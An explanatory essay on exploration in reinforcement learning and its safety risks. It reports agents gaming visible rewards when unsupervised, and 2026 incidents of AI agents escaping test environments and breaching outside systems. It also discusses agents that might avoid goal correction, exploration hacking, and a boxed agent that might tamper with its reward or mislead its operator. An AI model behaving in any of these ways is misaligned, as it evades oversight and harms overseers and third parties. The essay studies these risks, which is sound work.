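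Better exploration would make this agent safer, but not completely safe. Always taking the shortcut earns an average visible reward of 32 and a hidden score of 17. Taking the detour only under supervision earns 44 and 29. An agent that explored enough would recover half of the lost hidden score by maximizing visible reward. It would not recover the rest, because the shortcut still earns more visible reward without supervision.

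In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, and it earns visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow, even though laps would have earned more visible reward. At the two larger sizes, stepping back and forth earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero, while laps would have earned up to about 50 on the visible measure and 45 to 50 on the hidden one. No training attempt ever completed a lap, so GRPO had no laps to reinforce. Language models can do the task, since a far larger one, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the grid.

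In Island Navigation, the grid meant to test safe exploration, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, which they apparently mistook for the goal. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and entering the water ends the episode, so entering it quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but the others did not do so reliably.

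Adding the usual entropy term to encourage exploration didn't change the models' habits at a coefficient of 0.01, and at 0.1 it made them produce incoherent text. Prompting the model to consider unexplored regions delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that an entropy term varies individual words, whereas finding a safe route requires sticking with a different plan for many steps. Training did work for models of every size in Distributional Shift, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal despite lava that may have moved, and where the visible reward already measures safety.

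### Safety rules from one-bit warnings

Gallego's own experiment gives the agent a separate signal for danger. A language model plans its moves in a grid. After each episode, it receives its reward and one bit per step indicating whether that step was dangerous, with no explanation. The model then reviews a few episodes and writes rules for itself, which it follows in the next round. Its weights never change, so everything it has learned is in the rules.

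Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in five gridworlds, running three rounds of three episodes in each and repeating the whole procedure three times. With Claude, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in all five grids. In a box-pushing grid, for example, it learned that pushing the box from the north was dangerous and from the west was safe. Absent Supervisor was harder, and Claude's hidden score there ranged from 17 to 41, with a median of 25, while Gemini reached the full 41 in every repetition.

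Agents that reviewed only their rewards often became less safe. In Boat Race, Claude started out going round the track correctly, with a hidden score of 20, but in the median repetition its score had fallen to −10 by the last round. The comparison is not quite fair, because the reward-only agents received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the dangerous ones, and may have taken this as approval.

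The agent has to do something dangerous before it gets a warning. In the one repetition that Gallego reports round by round, Claude received 11 warnings in the first 15 episodes, spread over four of the five grids, and none in later rounds. A neural network trained from scratch would need to make far more mistakes. But if each warning had followed a real crash, the agent would have crashed 11 times to learn what to avoid in four grids. A monitor that stops dangerous actions before they take effect, as the human overseer did in the Atari games, would prevent these crashes, but it has to recognise the danger in advance.

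Gallego concedes that the rules "only cover experienced failure modes". If a route carries a 1% crash risk and the monitor flags only actual crashes, nine trips have less than a 9% chance of producing a warning. Without a warning, the agent would probably write no rule about the route. When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, though by 59% in Absent Supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more harm than false alarms.

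One advantage of written rules over trained weights is that a person can read and correct them. A company could also give the rules to its other agents so that they don't have to repeat the first agent's mistakes. The experiment did not test whether the rules work outside the grid they came from.

### Attempts on live systems

Comparing several attempts at a task works best if each starts from the same situation. A simulator can usually be reset for each attempt, but a live website usually can't. If an agent tries four times to book the cheapest hotel room, it may make four bookings, and the first may take the room it was meant to find in the other three attempts. Designers can avoid this by training the agent on recreated websites, provided it stays inside them.

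In 2026 several agents escaped their test environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in July, OpenAI models in an internal test gained internet access and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes from their own test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

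OpenAI interrupted training twice. The first interruption was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, part of a slowdown in development. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. In September, an agent in training got limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

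Business Standard and The Tribune attribute the unintended access to weaknesses in the isolation. Neither they nor Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* names an exploration incentive as a cause. The July breach happened during a test, so any such incentive could have contributed only through habits the model learned in earlier training. A model can also take rare actions without such an incentive if it makes enough attempts. If a rare action happens during training and helps with the task, training makes it more likely.

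OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored activity needs. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff should pause the activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 more actions in that hour, so the monitoring limits how long an incident lasts but may not prevent it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that outside evaluators will also examine the training, including METR, which will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

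Under the stricter rule OpenAI announced on 23 October, its most advanced models train without internet access. Engadget describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse instead of live sites. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and most evaluation, and plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". An agent can explore stored pages without affecting anyone outside, but it can't learn from them how a live service or its users would respond to its actions.

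## Whose goal does the exploration serve?

An agent that explores stored web pages may become very good at finding things on them but still look for the wrong things. Evan Hubinger raised this kind of worry in his exchange with Rohin Shah. He observes that exploring is usually a means to an end, so a capable agent should explore where the information helps it reach its goal, and weigh that benefit against the reward it gives up.

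His second premise is that the agent's goal is whatever training has produced, which may differ from what the designers intended. Training favours behaviour that earns reward, and several goals can lead to the same behaviour in the training environment. The agent will therefore look for information that serves the goal it has, and it has no reason to look for information that would help people correct that goal.

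Hubinger's example is an agent trained on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the end. The designers then put it in a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. The agent might get lost, or it might go to the end as intended. Hubinger worries most that it will navigate well but go to the arrow, because it will then have kept its skills and be using them for the wrong goal. Exploring the larger maze would help this agent reach the arrow sooner, but would not lead it to try both the arrow and the end to see which is right.

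He distinguishes capability exploration, which collects data that make the agent better at pursuing its current goal, from objective exploration, which collects data that improve the goal itself. An agent that is certain its goal is to reach the arrow would go there whatever it learned about the end of the maze, so the usual formula assigns zero value to information about the end.

Where the agent explores also matters. In the original mazes, the arrow is at the end of the maze, so every successful run fits both goals and exploring there cannot distinguish the two goals.

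### Who chooses what to explore?

Shah doubted that the argument applied to across-episode exploration, where, as he had pointed out, the agent explores according to a rule designed by people. A maze agent with a bonus for visiting new places would go to the end of the maze because it is new, even if the end matters little to the agent's goal. If the designers also reward reaching the end, the visit provides training data that could correct the goal.

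Hubinger suggested that across-episode exploration should arise naturally, since an agent with a fixed goal would want training to make it better at achieving that goal without changing the goal. Shah replied that deep reinforcement learning optimises reward within an episode, and that such exploration would arise only from an algorithm that planned across episodes, which he called "quite a weird thing" to use. He asked for a concrete environment and algorithm. Hubinger later limited the claim to agents that are aware of their own training process, and called even that a tricky question.

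Shah's reply fits exploration by random actions and bonuses better than exploration by language models. When a language model is trained by repeated attempts, its own choices produce nearly all the data. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a model's own aims can shape its exploration and, through that, what training changes.

Shah also argued that an agent has a reason for objective exploration if it is uncertain about its goal. Suppose the maze agent believes with probability 0.9 that the designers want it to go to the arrow and with probability 0.1 that they want it to go to the end. The right choice earns 1 per maze and the wrong one earns 0. Going to the arrow then earns 0.9 on average, so knowing the answer is worth another 0.1 per maze. If finding out loses 3 in reward, it is worthwhile when more than 30 mazes remain. With a well-specified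 distribution over possible goals, such an agent needs no special method for exploring them. People could also tell it the answer, which avoids the loss.

Hubinger agreed but thought most of the difficulty remained. It wasn't obvious to him what such an agent would look like, how to train one, or how to verify that training had succeeded. He also saw no clear way to choose the distribution or have the agent learn it.

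In the maze example, much seems to depend on that distribution. If the agent gives the arrow a probability of 0.999, finding out is worthwhile only with more than 3,000 mazes to come. If it has ruled out the end entirely, finding out is never worthwhile. Verification is hard because, in a test of 20 mazes, an agent that is 90% sure of the arrow behaves exactly like one that is certain.

### Mazes that separate the goals

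A training program can do the objective exploration for the agent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to either the cheese or the corner. With standard training on randomly drawn mazes, it tended to learn to go to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the mouse learned to ignore an empty dish when only 1% of the mazes had the cheese off the dish.

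Mazes that separate the two goals have little effect on average reward if they are rare. If each maze is worth at most 1 and a share $\alpha$ of them separate the goals, a mouse that always heads for the corner falls short of the best average by at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average can therefore produce this mouse whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

To fix this, the researchers use a second program that searches for mazes where the mouse has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best policy for that maze would. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the program trains it on more of those mazes. In theory, if the mouse can see the whole maze, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in every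 maze.

In the corner task, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the mazes had the cheese outside the corner. The strongest version, which could edit mazes and knew the highest possible reward in each, still worked in all three tasks when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But when it had to estimate the highest reward from past attempts, it did worse than standard training in the third task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests.

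These results support Hubinger's second premise, that training can produce an unintended goal, and they show that a designed search can supply data that corrects it. They don't test whether a capable agent's own exploration would improve its skills without changing its goal. Hubinger had asked for experiments comparing how different exploration methods affect skills and goals, but there seem to have been none since 2025.

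The remedy assumes that designers can train the agent in the rare situations and that their reward is correct there. It should also be run in a simulator, because a program that searches for high regret looks for the agent's worst failures. On real streets, it would send the delivery robot to the icy bridge.

### Random actions and learned exploration

Hubinger thought random exploration was easier to make safe than learned exploration. He reasoned that if the policy is safe, engineers only need to check whether the environment can tolerate random actions, which he considered a standard engineering question. Shah objected that epsilon-greedy exploration is not safe in the field's usual sense, because a random action can lead into a trap. Hubinger accepted this and said he had meant safety on average.

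Suppose the delivery robot spends ten steps of every trip beside a canal, and at each step one of its four actions would put it in the water. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, it randomly picks that action 2.5% of the time, so it has a 22% chance of falling in on each trip. An engineer can calculate this before the first trip and put up a railing. A danger that takes ten particular wrong moves to reach hardly needs a railing, because random actions would almost never produce that sequence.

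A robot with learned exploration could do much better at the canal, because it can learn to stay away from the edge while it tries new streets. But a bonus for visiting new places could also lead it to make the ten wrong moves on purpose, or to go through a gap in the railing. Random exploration is therefore most dangerous where a single action is fatal, while learned exploration is most dangerous where reaching the danger takes a plan. Hubinger is right that random exploration is easier to analyse, but that doesn't mean it does less harm.

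The analysis also doesn't account for where random actions lead. A policy that is safe without them is safe in the places it normally goes, but not necessarily elsewhere. One random turn may put the robot on a street it has never seen, and from there the policy itself may steer the robot into the canal.

### Learning to care about later episodes

Rewarding an agent for collecting data may change its goal in another way. LaMer's agent, for example, learns to give up reward on an early attempt for information it can use in the rest of its three-attempt trial. An agent trying to maximise reward over those three attempts would behave much the same on the first attempt as one trying to maximise reward from then on, so training on that attempt may not determine which goal the agent learns, as with the arrow and the end of the maze.

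An agent with the longer-term goal would have reason to influence what happens after the trial, including who supervises it and how they train it. By Hubinger's argument, it might also avoid producing data that would lead training to change its goal.

An ordinary exploration bonus gives less cause for this worry, because the agent receives it within the episode. A robot that takes a new street for the bonus doesn't need to care about tomorrow's trips. LaMer's training also provides a partial correction. No later reward counts towards the third attempt, so an agent that still sacrifices reward for information on that attempt loses credit. But training would do little or nothing to correct an agent that seldom gets a chance to affect later trials, or that can do so with little or no loss of reward.

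Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's agent still did better than the ordinary one on puzzles with more boxes or mines than it had trained on. They did not test whether the agent acted to benefit anything beyond its three attempts.

The closest evidence is older and doesn't involve exploration. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test, population-based training led agents to give up reward to benefit their future selves. This was more likely in larger populations, which have a better chance of containing an unusually cooperative agent for the training process to copy. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner wouldn't inherit the results of its own choices. This greatly reduced the effect, but when there were ten learners and training copied agents very often, they still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. It appears that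 no one has tested whether rewarding exploration has a similar effect.

### A short-sighted agent with a mentor

One response is to limit the agent's goal to the current episode and have a person explore. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that works this way, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its answers and enters rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends and its remaining steps all earn zero reward.

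BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, explains that BoMAI would gain nothing by acquiring power in the outside world. Its actions can affect that world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximise.

Such an agent has no reason to collect data for later episodes. A human mentor, separate from the operator, therefore takes over for whole episodes, whereas the mentor of the later agent Mentee takes over step by step. At the start of each episode the probability of this is

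$$p = \min(1,\; \eta\,\mathrm{IG}),$$

where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain about the world and the mentor's policy, and $\eta$ is a constant. With $\eta$ at 0.1 and 2 bits to gain, the mentor takes the episode with probability 20%.

In each episode, BoMAI expects to gain at least $p \times \mathrm{IG}$ of information, which is at least $p^2/\eta$. It starts with finite uncertainty, so the sum of $p^2$ over all episodes must be finite. If it starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty, then by its own initial beliefs it should expect $p$ to exceed 10% in at most 10,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement tends to zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would.

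In a discussion of his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Michael Cohen explained why he uses a person to explore. The automatic explorers he had considered were so curious that they would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code".

The proof for BoMAI, like the one for Mentee, assumes that the truth is among the agent's initial hypotheses. To ensure this, BoMAI has to consider so many hypotheses that nobody could run the algorithm.

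A second assumption is necessary because BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits all the data as well as the true one does. Acting on it, BoMAI could try to trick the operator into starting something that changes the number after the door opens.

Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells gets an initial weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ below 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, 20 extra cells reduce a model's initial weight by a factor of about a million. The true model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, and they assume that any accurate model in which tampering pays off needs more memory than that. Under this assumption, the probability that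 BoMAI eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as $\beta$ goes to zero. Their evidence for the assumption is modest. Among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

This proves safety only in the limit, though Cohen suspects that the agent would be unambitious for its whole life. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion that one should then judge the agent's usefulness in the limit too. The number of calculations BoMAI needs for planning grows exponentially with episode length, and Christiano expected that a group of people with the same resources would do at least as well.

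Wei Dai saw a bigger problem in the operator rewarding answers that look good, whether or not they are good. Someone relying on those answers would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen answered that people could improve the system by trial and error, since it posed no danger to the outside world. For instance, they could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. Wei Dai replied that BoMAI would also optimise that argument to sound convincing, so people would have to work through an exponentially growing tree of arguments and counterarguments.

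Dai also gave an example in which the short episode itself causes harm. If the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, BoMAI has an incentive to answer no even when they do, because a yes would make the operator leave the room and end BoMAI's reward.
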